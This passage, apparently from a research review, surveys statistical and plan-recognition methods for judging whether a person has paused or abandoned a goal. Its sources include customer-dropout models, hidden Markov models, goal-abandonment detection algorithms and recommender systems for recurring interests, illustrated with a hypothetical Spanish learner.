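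Using a single return rate is another simplification. Suppose half of the dormant learners return at a rate of 0.095 a week and the other half at 0.005, which keeps the average at 0.05. After a year, nearly all of the fast group has returned, but most of the slow group is still away. The chance of abandonment after 52 weeks is then 56% instead of 87%. An assistant that applied the average rate to everyone would be far too confident after a long silence that a learner had given up, and would make the error of false abandonment with the people who take longest to come back.

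The calculation also leaves out people who give up a dormant goal during the silence, as many did in the shelving experiment. If dormant learners gave up at a rate of 0.02 a week, the chance of abandonment after 26 weeks would be 82% instead of 65%. Some of that increase would come from goals dropped during the silence, and the assistant could not tell when they were dropped.

### Accurate forecasts and uncertain departures

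A company can test its forecasts by waiting to see what people buy, but it can't test its estimates of who has left this way, because customers who have left and customers who are between purchases both buy nothing.

Jerath, Fader and Hardie (2011), in *New Perspectives on Customer “Death” Using a Generalization of the Pareto/NBD Model*, examined how much this matters. They built a *periodic-death model*, in which customers can drop out only at fixed intervals, such as every few weeks, and each customer has a set chance of leaving each time. If the interval is very short, the model becomes the Pareto/NBD. If it is longer than the whole record, no customer can drop out during the record. They fitted the model to the same 2,357 CDNOW customers and compared it with competing models.

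The table gives each model's log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the first 39 weeks. Values closer to zero are better. The median lifetime is the time by which half the customers would have dropped out. Jerath and colleagues plot the BG/NBD's median on a scale from 200 to 1,000 weeks, and the figure here follows from the model's published estimates. The last column is the average percentage error in forecasting cumulative repeat sales over the next 39 weeks.

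| When customers can drop out | Log-likelihood | Median lifetime | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (NBD) | −9,763.7 | No dropout | 10.4% |
| At any moment (Pareto/NBD) | −9,595.0 | 25.0 weeks | 1.4% |
| Every three weeks (periodic death) | −9,585.6 | 27.8 weeks | 0.9% |
| Right after a repeat purchase (BG/NBD) | −9,582.4 | About 570 weeks | 2.6% |

The model without dropout is clearly wrong, and the other three fit about equally well. The periodic-death model's advantage over the Pareto/NBD is statistically significant but small compared with either model's advantage over the one without dropout, and the two models' median lifetimes differ by less than three weeks. The BG/NBD fits best, and under it half of the customers would still be active after nearly eleven years.

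This happens because the BG/NBD includes many people who buy extremely rarely. The model lets customers leave only after a repeat purchase, so these people hardly ever can. A customer who would buy once in ten years and a customer who has gone for good have the same 39-week record, and the BG/NBD counts many such people as still active. Jerath and colleagues found the same thing among 5,479 shoppers at a Turkish grocery store. The medians there were 41.8 weeks under the Pareto/NBD, 45.2 under the periodic-death model and again several hundred under the BG/NBD, which this time fitted worst of the three.

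Forecasts don't settle the matter either. When Jerath and colleagues set the interval at ten weeks instead of three, the estimated median lifetime at CDNOW rose to 45 weeks. The model fitted the first 39 weeks noticeably worse, but its error in forecasting cumulative sales was only 0.7%, slightly smaller than with three weeks. A manager who looked only at the sales forecasts would have had no reason to doubt the 45 weeks. Korkmaz, Kuik and Fok (2013), in *Counting Your Customers*, remark that models with quite different assumptions tend to predict about equally well, and propose testing them on when each customer will next buy. That test is stricter, but it still checks predictions about purchases, which customers who have left no longer make.

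This matters less to a shop, which mostly needs to know how much it will sell. Jerath and colleagues still recommend the Pareto/NBD for that purpose. But Ruth's assistant has to decide whether to keep paying for her course, so it needs to know whether she has left, which is what these models estimate least reliably.

### Regular habits

All the models so far assume that people act at random moments, but Ruth's calls are on Tuesdays. Fader, Hardie and Shang (2010), in *Customer-Base Analysis in a Discrete-Time Noncontractual Setting*, adapted the Pareto/NBD to cases like this, where people have a fixed series of opportunities and take or skip each one. They developed their version for a charity that records whether each supporter donates in a given year.

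Suppose Ruth joins four out of five Tuesday calls while she is active, and has a 5% chance of dropping out before each call. If she misses two in a row, there are three possible explanations. She may have dropped out before the first, with probability 0.05. She may have missed the first by chance and dropped out before the second, with probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0095. Or she may still be active and have missed both by chance, with probability (0.95 × 0.2)², or 0.0361. Her chance of still being active is the third probability divided by the sum of all three, or 38%. It was 79% after one missed call, and would be 10% after three.

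If she had called at random times instead, with the same weekly average and the same risk of dropping out, her chance after three empty weeks would be 49%. An active person who calls at random has many more empty weeks than one who calls on a fixed evening.

People can also be regular without a timetable. Platzer and Reutterer (2016), in *Ticking Away the Moments*, extended the Pareto/NBD by giving each customer a measure of regularity, k, as well as an average rate. When k is 1, a customer's actions fall at random. When k is higher, the gaps between them are more even, and when it is lower, they come in clumps, as when someone watches a whole series in a weekend and then nothing for a month.

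The effect on the simple formula is large. The table shows the chance that a person is still active if she acts once a week on average and has a 0.1 probability of dropping out after each action.

| Silence | Clumpy (k = 0.5) | Random (k = 1) | Regular (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| 2 weeks | 59% | 55% | 28% |
| 3 weeks | 43% | 31% | 2% |

After one week, the regular person is the most likely of the three to be active, because her next action has only just fallen due. Two weeks later she has almost certainly stopped. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Values* (2021) points out that a company that assumes random timing will therefore be too optimistic about a customer who buys at regular intervals and is overdue. Platzer and Reutterer found that even mild regularity improved predictions about individual customers, and stronger regularity improved them more. The improvement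 was especially useful for customers who used to buy very often and had recently paused for longer than usual.

Their method needs only one more number from each person's record, the sum of the logarithms of the gaps, but it takes a lot of computing. Ghosh and Schein replaced one curve in the model with a similar one that is easier to work with. They fitted the new model to five million customers of a subscription-based online retailer in eight minutes, and they estimate that the older method would have taken three to four days. On smaller samples, where both could run, the predictions were about equally good. However, the new model needs every gap in a person's history, not just a summary. This requirement would add little burden for an assistant that already keeps a full calendar for each user.

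Regular behavior makes a later silence informative, though, only if the regularity comes from the person and not from her arrangements. An assistant that had seen only Ruth's first four months would think she called very regularly, and by the third week of her trip to Mexico it would be almost certain that she had stopped. She had indeed stopped calling, but she had not given up her goal.

Regular habits can only show sooner that someone has stopped acting, and that part of the inference was already quick. In the calculation with dormant learners, a perfectly regular weekly habit would let the assistant rule out an active goal earlier, but the assistant would still start with odds of two to one in favor of dormancy and would still have to wait for the dormant learners to return.

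A pattern of regular returns to the goal would help much more. Someone who has taken up Spanish every spring for six years, before a summer trip, leaves the goal dormant for most of each year. If they go a whole spring without a lesson, that is stronger evidence that they have given up than the nine months of silence before it.

### Letting people move between states

In a *hidden Markov model*, a person is always in one of a few hidden states, moves between them with certain probabilities, and acts more or less often depending on the state. The three-state calculation above is related but simpler. In the full model, people can also go dormant, return and go dormant again, as most long-term Argus users did.

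An assistant using such a model would update its estimate each week by first predicting which state Ruth is probably in now, then correcting that prediction for what she did. Suppose that from one week to the next an active learner stays active with probability 0.9, goes dormant with probability 0.08 and gives up with probability 0.02. Suppose also that active learners take lessons in seven weeks out of ten, and that no one else takes any. Ruth took a lesson last week, so she was active then. Before looking at this week's record, the assistant gives her a 90% chance of being active, 8% of being dormant and 2% of having given up.

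The assistant then sees that she took no lesson. An active learner has a 30% chance of doing nothing in a week, while one who is dormant or has given up is certain to do nothing, so the weights are now 0.27 for active, 0.08 for dormant and 0.02 for given up. Dividing each by their total gives 73%, 22% and 5%. The next week, the assistant starts from these figures and repeats both steps. If dormant learners have a 5% chance each week of becoming active again and a 1% chance of giving up, then after three empty weeks she is 15% likely to be active, 66% likely to be dormant and 19% likely to have given up. A single lesson in the fourth week would put her back at 100% active.

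*A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics* applies this approach to gifts from university alumni, sorting them into three states according to their relationship with the university. The probabilities of moving between states also depend on contact between alumni and the university, so an encounter can shift someone into a more generous state for years. Similarly, an assistant's own actions partly determine the return rate. If it sends Ruth a reminder every month, a return rate measured among people who received no reminders will no longer apply to her.

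An ordinary hidden Markov model is also memoryless, meaning that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long someone has already been in it. *Detecting User Exits from Online Behavior* (2022) explains this limitation and proposes a version where the chance does depend on time. The difference can be very large for dormant goals. Suppose that all of the dormant learners have put Spanish aside until September, and that 80% of them will start again that month. Once the assistant has ruled out an active goal, the chance of abandonment is 33%. It stays at 33% through June, July and August, because nobody with a dormant goal would have returned by then. By the end of September only a fifth of the dormant learners are still silent, so the chance of abandonment for anyone who hasn't returned is 71%. An assistant that assumed a constant return rate would have wrongly raised its estimate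 all summer, then raised it too little in September.

Fitting a model like this requires observing enough absences and returns to estimate how long each state lasts, and researchers often skip that step. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) uses data from the period when Sweden temporarily capped gamblers' deposits. Within each run of consecutive active days, its model infers which of four hidden patterns of play a gambler is in from the money staked, the time played, the deposits and the number of sessions. A day without gambling ends the run, and the model starts afresh when the gambler returns. This within-run analysis doesn't cover the gaps or what decides whether a gambler returns.

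Even with good data on absences, the researcher chooses the names of a model's states. A hidden Markov model fitted to lesson records might well produce two silent states, one that people leave at a rate of 0.05 a week and another that they leave at 0.005, and a researcher would naturally call the first "dormant" and the second "abandoned". The two states differ only in how soon people come back, so "abandoned" would also include someone who wants to speak Spanish as much as ever but won't have a free evening for four years.

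## What do actions that run against a goal show?

After Ruth has been silent about Spanish for eight weeks, her assistant can rule out an active goal, but it can't tell whether she has put Spanish aside or given it up. Suppose the assistant also handles her calendar, email and payments, and finds in June that she has joined a choir that rehearses on Tuesday evenings. Joining the choir is a *contrary action*, an observed action that does not serve the goal or works against it.

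Plan recognition programs interpret such actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, explains that many of them start from a plan library, which lists possible goals and the steps that lead to each. If a man boils water and grates cheese, the program looks for goals whose plans include both steps. When several goals fit, it may rank them by probability.

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) borrows Cohen, Perrault and Allen's distinction between keyhole recognition, in which a program watches someone act without addressing it, and intended recognition, in which the person acts so that the program will understand her. Ruth's assistant is doing keyhole recognition, since Ruth joined the choir because she likes singing, not to tell the assistant anything about Spanish.

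The recognizer usually has to work out the goal. Ruth told her assistant her goal in January, so the assistant instead has to judge whether that goal still explains her actions.

### Too many actions that don't fit

Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called this an open problem and proposed a solution. They detail it in a patent application from the same year, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, for a system that could watch a chemical plant's operators and step in if their commands looked dangerous. A recognizer that never closes a goal accumulates plans that nobody means to finish, and it slows down as it tries to complete them all. Geib and Goldman were reluctant to rely on questions because they are a burden and some people won't answer honestly. Ruth, unlike an intruder in a chemical plant, has no good reason to lie.

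Their method starts from the *pending set*, the actions a person could take next because she has done whatever must come before them. She takes one, which may make others available, and then chooses again. A fully general model would account for her dropping any combination of her goals after each action. With ten goals, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to consider each time, and the probability of her dropping each goal would have to be specified in advance. Geib and Goldman instead assume that she has dropped nothing and look for signs that this assumption is wrong.

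If her actions as a whole became very improbable, the recognizer could infer that its model was wrong, but not which goal to remove. Geib and Goldman therefore calculate, for each goal separately, how probable it is that a run of actions would include none that serve it. Suppose that at the i-th action of the run she had nᵢ actions available, of which mᵢ served the goal, and that she was equally likely to choose any of them. The probability that none of her k actions served the goal is:

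(1 − m₁/n₁) × (1 − m₂/n₂) × … × (1 − mₖ/nₖ)

If 30% of a person's available actions serve the goal at each step, the probability of ten in a row that don't is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Once this probability falls below a threshold the system's owner chose, the recognizer treats the goal as abandoned and removes the actions that served it from the pending set. Often several explanations fit the same actions. The recognizer then applies the test within each explanation, and the probability of abandonment is the combined weight of the explanations in which it treats the goal as abandoned, divided by the total weight of all the explanations.

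The recognizer takes longer to infer that someone has given up a goal when the goal plays a smaller part in their life. With a threshold of 5%, it needs five actions if half of the available ones serve the goal, nine if 30% do, and 59 if only one in twenty does. Spanish takes up an even smaller share of most people's weeks than that.

The 3% is the probability of ten such actions if she still holds the goal, not the probability that she still holds it, which also depends on how common abandonment is. Suppose one person in a hundred had given up the goal before the ten actions began, and people who have given it up never do anything that serves it. The ten actions then raise the probability of abandonment from 1% to 26%. If one in ten had given it up, the probability rises from 10% to 80%. Geib and Goldman's shortcut avoids estimating how often people drop each goal, but without that estimate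 nobody can say how reliable a given threshold is.

The formula also treats every action as a separate choice, whereas people tend to carry on with what they are doing. Suppose Ruth decides each evening what to work on, chooses Spanish on 30% of evenings, and takes ten actions on whatever she has chosen. The probability of an evening with ten actions and no Spanish is then 70%. A recognizer that multiplied in 70% for each of the ten actions would calculate about 3%, and might conclude that she had given up Spanish after she spent one evening on her tax return.

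### Counting wasted steps

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, present an algorithm that needs the goal, the starting situation, and a description of what each action requires and changes, but no plan library. They designed it for software agents that take on tasks for one another, so that an agent waiting for a delivery can find out early whether the agent responsible has stopped working on it.

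The algorithm first finds the goal's *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point on every route to the goal. For example, to get a box from a warehouse in one city to an airport in another, an agent must have the box in a truck, at the first airport and on a plane. The algorithm predicts what the agent might sensibly do next from the landmarks the agent has already reached or could reach in one action. After every action, it also estimates how many more actions the agent needs to reach the goal. It counts an action as wasted only if it had not predicted that action and the estimate went up.

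Using both conditions helps because each is unreliable alone. In a set of problems about drivers and trucks, only 19% of the actions that landmarks alone flagged as wasted were wasted. For one of the distance estimates alone, the figure was 47%. When Pereira and colleagues combined landmarks with that estimate, it was 100%.

The algorithm also checks for facts that no later action can restore, because losing one may make the goal unreachable. If the goal is unreachable, the algorithm reports abandonment at once. Otherwise, it compares the number of wasted actions with a tolerance, which is the share of all observed actions that the waiting agent will accept as wasted.

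In their delivery example, a plane has committed to carrying two boxes from one airport to two others, and up to 30% of its actions may be wasted. It collects the boxes, flies back to where it came from, returns, and then delivers both. Two of its nine actions are wasted, which is within the limit of 2.7 (9 × 0.3), so the algorithm classes the plane as still committed.

Since the agents are supposed to monitor each other as they work, it is worth applying the same rule before the flight is over:

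| Actions so far | Wasted | Allowed at 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | Committed |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Abandoned |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 | Abandoned |
| 7 | 2 | 2.1 | Committed |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 | Committed |

An agent that checked after every action would have concluded after the fifth that the plane had given up its goal, and might have hired another plane. The plane had made only one pointless round trip, but so early that there were few other actions to outweigh it.

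In a second example, with a tolerance of zero, a truck loads a box, makes two unnecessary stops and drives to the box's destination. The algorithm reports that the truck has abandoned its commitment, although it has just arrived with the box on board. The extra stops are evidence of poor service, which may well matter to someone paying for the truck by the hour, but they are not evidence that the truck has given up its goal.

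Pereira and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems in each of eight planning domains, with ten problems at each of three tolerances. They describe the tolerances as 0%, 10% and 30% but report results for 0%, 5% and 10%. With no tolerance, the algorithm detected every abandoned commitment in six domains and 80% of them in the other two. The average detection rate across the domains fell from 95% with no tolerance to 82.5% at a tolerance of 10%. The algorithm raised false alarms in only two domains, and only when the tolerance was zero.

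These are good results, but every detection rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each one comes from about five abandoned commitments. The test was also fairly easy. Pereira and colleagues describe the committed agents as staying within the tolerance, and they made sure that the extra steps never put the goal out of reach. We therefore can't tell how the algorithm would treat someone who takes many extra steps but still reaches the goal, or how much the check for lost possibilities adds.

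The algorithm also has to observe every action, a requirement that Pereira and colleagues hope to relax. Ruth's assistant does know her original goal, but it sees only what passes through her accounts. If she spends every Sunday speaking Spanish with a neighbor, the record won't show it. The recognizer in Geib and Goldman's patent application partly allows for this, since it can assume that a person took unobserved actions if she could plausibly have taken them unseen.

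### Why neither method can use inactivity

Both methods count actions, so neither can use inactivity as evidence. If Ruth does nothing for a year, she wastes no actions and never exceeds the 30% threshold, so Pereira and colleagues' algorithm would class her as committed for as long as she stayed inactive. Geib and Goldman's formula gains no new factors while she does nothing, so its result doesn't change. To use inactivity as well, the assistant would have to add a model of waiting times, such as the Pareto/NBD.

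The two methods also differ in how they treat actions that have nothing to do with the goal. Buying groceries doesn't bring Ruth closer to speaking Spanish, so under Geib and Goldman's method it adds to the evidence that she has given up the goal. But it doesn't take her further away, so under Pereira and colleagues' rule it is not wasted. It still counts toward the total, which raises the number of wasted actions she may take. With a tolerance of 30%, two wasted actions out of five would count as abandonment, but if she also bought groceries five times, she would have wasted two out of ten and would count as committed again.

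Neither treatment seems right for Ruth. Her groceries are no evidence about Spanish either way, so they should change nothing.

### When the goal changes partway

Another approach is to assign each possible goal a probability and update it after every action. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people understand one another this way. The observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally, given what they believe. She works out how probable each action would be under each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals from the actions.

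A man is crossing a square with a café on one side and a station on the other. Each step toward the café is three times as likely if he wants coffee as if he wants a train, and the reverse holds for each step toward the station. An observer who starts at even odds and sees ten steps toward the café should put the odds on coffee at 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If the man then turns around, she needs to see ten steps toward the station just to return to even odds, and he may have boarded a train by then.

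The observer can avoid this delay by allowing that the goal may change. If she assumes a 5% chance before each step that he has switched, her confidence that he wants coffee never rises above about 97%. The first step toward the station lowers it to 81%, the second to 54% and the third to 28%. If she assumes a 20% chance, a single step lowers it from 89% to 48%, so she will also think he has changed his mind when he makes a small detour, such as walking around a puddle.

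Baker and colleagues compared models of this kind with human judges, who watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged which of several marked places each was heading for. Their earlier paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested judgments people made both during the movement and looking back. A model in which the goal could change matched those judgments better than a model with one fixed goal. People apparently take a clear change of direction as a change of goal rather than a clumsy route to the old one. But the figures had no concerns outside the mazes, and the judges had only a few goals to choose from.

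The delay also affects robots. In a demonstration in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot shared a cooking task with one of the researchers, who changed goals partway through. A recursive Bayesian method identified the first goal but did not identify the second until the final step. The paper's own method checks for changes of goal, and in tests with several models of human behavior it generally identified the new goal sooner than the alternatives.

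Sometimes an action that doesn't fit a goal shows that the observer had guessed the wrong goal from the start. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives an example with lettered blocks. Someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", and an observer guesses that the word will be "pink". Then the person puts a "t" on the "p", which would be a poor move for anyone spelling "pink". The paper's model lowers the probability of "pink" and adds new guesses based on the latest move. A recommender that has inferred an interest from three clicks will often have made the same kind of mistake. Ruth's assistant is less likely to make it, because she told it what she wanted.

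Models with goal switching estimate what a person is heading for now, which can differ from what the person still wants. Suppose a man wants coffee the whole time, but leaves the path to the café to mail a letter before coming back for it. A switching model will correctly report two changes of direction. Inferring from the first change that he had given up on coffee would be a mistake, because that goal was only dormant.

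### Acting against a goal one still holds

Ruth might have many reasons to act against a goal she has kept. The choir may be another goal that she pursues alongside Spanish. In a military example in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013), a scout leaves his planned route and moves into some bushes. The program tracking him assigns a 64% probability to his having detected an enemy and 97% to his having adopted the goal of hiding, whether or not he has achieved it yet. His comrade should conclude that he needs help, and would be seriously mistaken to conclude that he had lost interest in reconnaissance. The program can make the right inference because soldiers follow standard procedures that specify what a scout does on meeting an enemy, but there are no such procedures for how Ruth spends her Tuesday evenings.

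A blocked route can produce similar behavior. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a cyclist who gets a flat tire on the way somewhere and stops riding to repair the bicycle so that he can get there. An observer who knew only that riding serves his goal would think he had given up. If Ruth's conversation service shuts down and she spends an hour comparing others, her search is evidence that she still wants to learn. If the assistant offers her a good replacement at the same price and she ignores it twice, the shutdown becomes a less convincing explanation for her silence.

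Someone on a detour usually returns to the route without help, so the assistant can often identify a detour by waiting. The plane in the delivery example went on to deliver both boxes. Waiting works less well for Ruth because a learner may need months to make her next move, whereas a plane that wastes two flights soon makes a third.

The action may also be a mistake, or someone other than Ruth may have taken it. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) allows for records that include actions outside the person's plan, for example because a sensor has failed. If a nephew borrows Ruth's phone and deletes her Spanish app, the log looks the same as if she had deleted it herself. If she reinstalls the app the next day, the deletion was probably a mistake. The assistant should give little weight to a single tap that takes no effort and is easy to reverse.

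Temptation is harder to recognize. Suppose a woman who is saving for a house spends 400 euros on a weekend in Rome and regrets it on Monday. Philosophers call this weakness of will and distinguish it from a change of mind. Her regret doesn't show in her bank records, but if she puts extra money aside in the following months, temptation explains the weekend better than abandonment does. It would also fit temptation if she dipped into her savings only when something attractive was in front of her, since someone who no longer wanted the house would have no reason to limit her spending to those occasions.

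### Actions that close off a return

The assistant can learn little from most of these actions about whether Ruth's goal is dormant or abandoned. In the earlier calculation, the chances after eight silent weeks were 57% dormant and 43% abandoned. If one in ten learners in each group takes up something new on Tuesdays, Ruth's joining the choir doesn't change either figure. The choir explains why she isn't calling, but she could have joined it while still meaning to return to Spanish, or because she has given Spanish up.

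An action is evidence that someone has given up a goal only if people who have given up are more likely to take it than people who are merely away. Actions that make returning harder meet this condition, because someone who means to return has a reason to avoid them. Suppose Ruth gives away her Spanish books and deletes the vocabulary lists she spent months making. If 20% of people who have given up do this, but only 2% of people with a dormant goal do, the chance that she has given up rises from 43% to 88%.

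If she keeps everything, the chance that she has given up falls only to 38%, because in this example four out of five people who give up never clear anything out. The numbers are invented, but it seems likely that many people leave the books on the shelf. Clearing things out can therefore be strong evidence that someone has given up, but an assistant that waited for it would miss most cases.

Even someone who gets rid of her books or equipment may still have the goal. A learner who has finished a beginners' course no longer needs the beginners' books, and a pianist may sell his piano because he has bought a better one or can't pay the rent. The assistant should check whether the person has replaced what she got rid of and whether she needed the money. Giving something away is stronger evidence that she has given up the goal if she could easily have kept it and it would be expensive to buy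 back.

Irreversible steps are the extreme case. Someone who has waited six years for a garden plot and gives up her place near the top of the list has probably stopped wanting one, provided that she knows she can't get the place back. Pereira and colleagues' algorithm omits that condition and reports abandonment whenever the goal is out of reach. This hardly matters to an agent waiting for a delivery, because the box won't come either way. But suppose the woman lost her place because she overlooked a renewal notice. An assistant that recorded her goal as abandoned would be wrong about what she wants, and would fail to tell her that she had lost her place, which she would urgently want to know.

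Taking up an incompatible goal is weaker evidence of giving up the old one than it seems. In Khan and Lespérance's logic, a higher-ranked goal that conflicts with learning Spanish only makes the Spanish goal inactive, and the accountancy exam would have conflicted with Ruth's Spanish only until December. A conflict is stronger evidence if it has no end date, and stronger still if it removes her reason for learning. If she took up Spanish to move to Valencia and then buys an apartment in Oslo, she can still learn the language, but the purchase is better evidence than any number of choir rehearsals that she no longer has her original reason to.

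Some actions are evidence that a person has not given up a goal. A weaver who moves to a smaller apartment and pays to store her loom almost certainly means to weave again, even if she hasn't touched it for two years. She is paying to keep that possibility open, which she would have no reason to do if she had given up weaving. If Ruth had manually renewed her Spanish course in June, that would also have been evidence that she hadn't given up, even if she hadn't opened a lesson.

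But Ruth's assistant renews the Spanish course for her. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* found that no existing system that its authors knew of properly handled the recognizing program's own actions. Such a program infers a person's plan, carries out part of it for her, and then has to interpret what she does next. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (2019) describes a demonstration in which the researchers entered the helper's actions into the same record as those of the person it was helping. When the helper chose a poor intermediate goal, its mistaken actions misled the recognition algorithms. If Ruth's assistant made the same error, it would count its own monthly payments for the course as evidence that she still wanted to learn Spanish.

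## How do recommenders handle interests that fade and come back?

Ruth told her assistant in January that she wanted to learn Spanish. Recommenders usually aren't told people's interests and have to infer them from what people click on, play or buy. Many store a person's interests as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and give each item a vector of the same length. To score an item for a person, the system multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two vectors and adds up the products.

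A recommender can go wrong when it averages interests that someone has at different times. Suppose a department store's website describes each customer and product with only two numbers, one for winter sports and one for gardening. A customer who skis every winter and gardens every summer might have the vector (0.5, 0.5). A ski jacket, at (1, 0), and a rake, at (0, 1), each score 0.5 for him. A garden gnome on skis, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7, so the store recommends it over the jacket in winter and over the rake in summer. Real vectors are much longer, but they can lead to the same error.

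*Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly interests change, using the histories of 4,997 people on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Neighboring items in a person's history had an average similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.24 after the histories were shuffled and 0.11 for pairs of items drawn at random. Most of the similarity came from short phases of interest, such as a week spent looking for a tent. But neighbors in a shuffled history were still about twice as similar as random pairs, so people also have tastes that outlast a phase. The site may have created some of the phases itself, since showing someone more tents after they click on one makes further clicks on tents more likely.

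### Forgetting at a fixed rate

The simplest way to keep old behavior from misleading the system is a sliding window. The store might use only the last 90 days of each customer's history and ignore the rest. Exponential decay is more gradual. Every action starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of its remaining weight every h days, so an action that is a days old has the weight:

2^(−a/h)

Suppose the half-life, h, is 30 days and our customer last looked at ski equipment on March 1. By November 26, 270 days or nine half-lives later, each click from that visit has a weight of 1/2^9, or 1/512. Even if he clicked on a hundred ski items that day, together they count for no more than a single click made ten weeks ago. The store therefore gives his interest in skiing almost no weight just as he starts thinking about new boots.

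A half-life of a year would preserve 60% of the weight. But it would preserve just as much for the washing machine he bought the same day, and he won't need another one for ten years, so no single half-life suits both purchases.

Decay also leaves a person's relative interests unchanged while they are completely inactive. If skiing made up 40% of the customer's profile in March and he does nothing on the site until November, it still makes up 40%, because all the weights have shrunk by the same factor. Skiing's share falls only if he does something else on the site, such as buying plants over the summer. A recommender that ranks topics by their share of the total therefore gets no information from complete inactivity, and treats activity elsewhere as evidence against whatever the person isn't doing.

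### A long-term profile and a recent one

Many systems keep separate long-term and short-term profiles so that a burst of new behavior doesn't overwrite an old interest. *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) does this with language models. One model looks for a reader's stable interests in her history on the book site Goodreads, and another looks for recent changes and temporary needs. If she buys three books about dinosaurs for a nephew, the purchase can shape this week's suggestions without being treated as a lasting interest.

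The system must still determine when a recent interest has become a lasting one. *PaperFlow* (2026), a daily research-paper recommender, compares a reader's long-term topics with her recent ones and places her in one of four states. She is "stable" when they match, "observing" when a new topic appears but has little evidence behind it, "shifting" when the evidence persists, and "recovered" once the system has rebalanced her old and new interests. A single click can't change her state. PaperFlow also limits how far a topic's weight can move in one update. If the limit were two percentage points a day, a topic that made up 30% of her profile would take at least 15 days to disappear.

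These precautions mostly concern new interests, and old topics decay without new activity to support them. If a biologist who studies frogs read only statistics for six months while preparing a grant application, the topic of frogs would gradually fade from her profile, whether or not she meant to return to it.

*ClawRec* (2026) draws finer distinctions in its rubric for grading descriptions of users. A grader gives each description 1 to 5 points for how well it separates active needs from cooling, expired and suppressed interests and from one-off tasks that the user has completed. These categories are close to the different states that might explain Ruth's silence. However, a description only gets full marks if it is faithful to the observed sequence of actions, and that sequence can be the same whether or not someone has given up.

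### Letting the profile change over time

In 2009, Yehuda Koren added time to the models that learn people's vectors from their ratings. As *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) explains, his model describes a person's taste on a given day as a sum:

taste on day t = fixed part + gradual drift + adjustment for day t

The model contributed to the solution of Netflix's well-known competition to predict film ratings. Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, calls it a corrective scheme rather than a model of how preferences change. This matters for the skier because the gradual part of the model moves in only one direction. If his interest fell from March to October, the model expects it to keep falling. The daily adjustment could capture a sudden return, but the system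 can estimate that adjustment only from what he does that day.

Newer models process a person's actions in order, and many keep several vectors for each person. With one vector for skiing and another for gardening, a store could recommend a ski jacket or a rake instead of an item that mixes the two interests. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (2025), a survey of these methods, notes that interests both shift and recur periodically.

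*Drift-Aware Multimodal User Representation Learning via Multi-Scale Temporal Modeling and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares a new recommender model, DUMoE, with an older one, MIND. For one user who switched back and forth between news and politics over twelve periods, DUMoE followed the switches with few mistakes, while MIND's predictions strayed into gaming and sports. The comparison covers only three users, chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often DUMoE would succeed. This user's interests were also never away for long, which makes them easier to follow than an interest that has been absent for months.

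A model needs some information about timing to predict that an interest will return. *Time Matters* (2025) models interests that recur every day or week and interests that people show only at certain hours, such as late at night. The same approach could help the skier if the store compared this November with earlier ones, which would require more than a year of his history or the histories of other skiers.

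### Getting bored and coming back

Kapoor drew on the psychology of boredom to explain when people return to an interest. People often tire of something because they have had too much of it, and like it again after a break. Kapoor looked for this pattern in the listening histories of about 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm. The analysis excluded tracks that began within five seconds of the end of the previous one, since these had probably played automatically from a playlist.

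The analysis estimated how likely listeners were to return to an artist at each point in an absence, given that they had not returned yet. It compared them with simulated listeners, some of whom chose artists at random in proportion to their usual tastes. Just after leaving an artist, real listeners were more likely to return than these simulated ones. Their return rate then dropped and rose again after a longer absence, but it stayed below the simulated rate. Kapoor attributes this gap to artists whom listeners were phasing out. The curve therefore includes both people taking a break from an artist and people who had given one up.

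In *Just in Time Recommendations*, Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015) built a model based on this idea, in which a listener is in one of two hidden states for each song she knows. She replays the song after short gaps while "sensitized" and after long gaps while "bored". The chance of leaving a state depends on how long she has been in it. While she is bored, her return rate first rises with time and then falls, so the best time to suggest the song again is some way into the absence.

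Kapoor fitted the model to three months of listening and tested it on the fourth. For every listening session, each method picked ten songs the listener already knew. In the table, precision is the share of those ten songs that she played, and recall is the share of the familiar songs she played that the method had picked.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Koren's model of drifting taste | 7.7% | 10.0% |
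| How often she had played each song | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Exponential decay | 13.3% | 18.4% |
| Boredom model | 16.4% | 21.5% |

Koren's model did worse than simply counting plays, but the test had it rank songs that one person already knew, whereas such models learn to predict ratings and find new items for people.

The boredom model had its clearest advantage on songs it classed as boring to the listener just before she replayed them. Its precision on these was 5.1%, compared with 2.2% for exponential decay, so even the better method was rarely right. On songs in the sensitized state, the two methods were almost equal, at 19.6% and 18.5%. Only about 23% of replays were of sensitized songs, so most were of songs the listener hadn't played for a while.

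The model also assumes that boredom always ends, because its two states alternate forever. It therefore treats a song the listener will never play again as one she has been bored with for an unusually long time. The test included only songs that a listener had played at least three times in three months, and four months of data is too short to show yearly returns, such as a Christmas song played again the next December.

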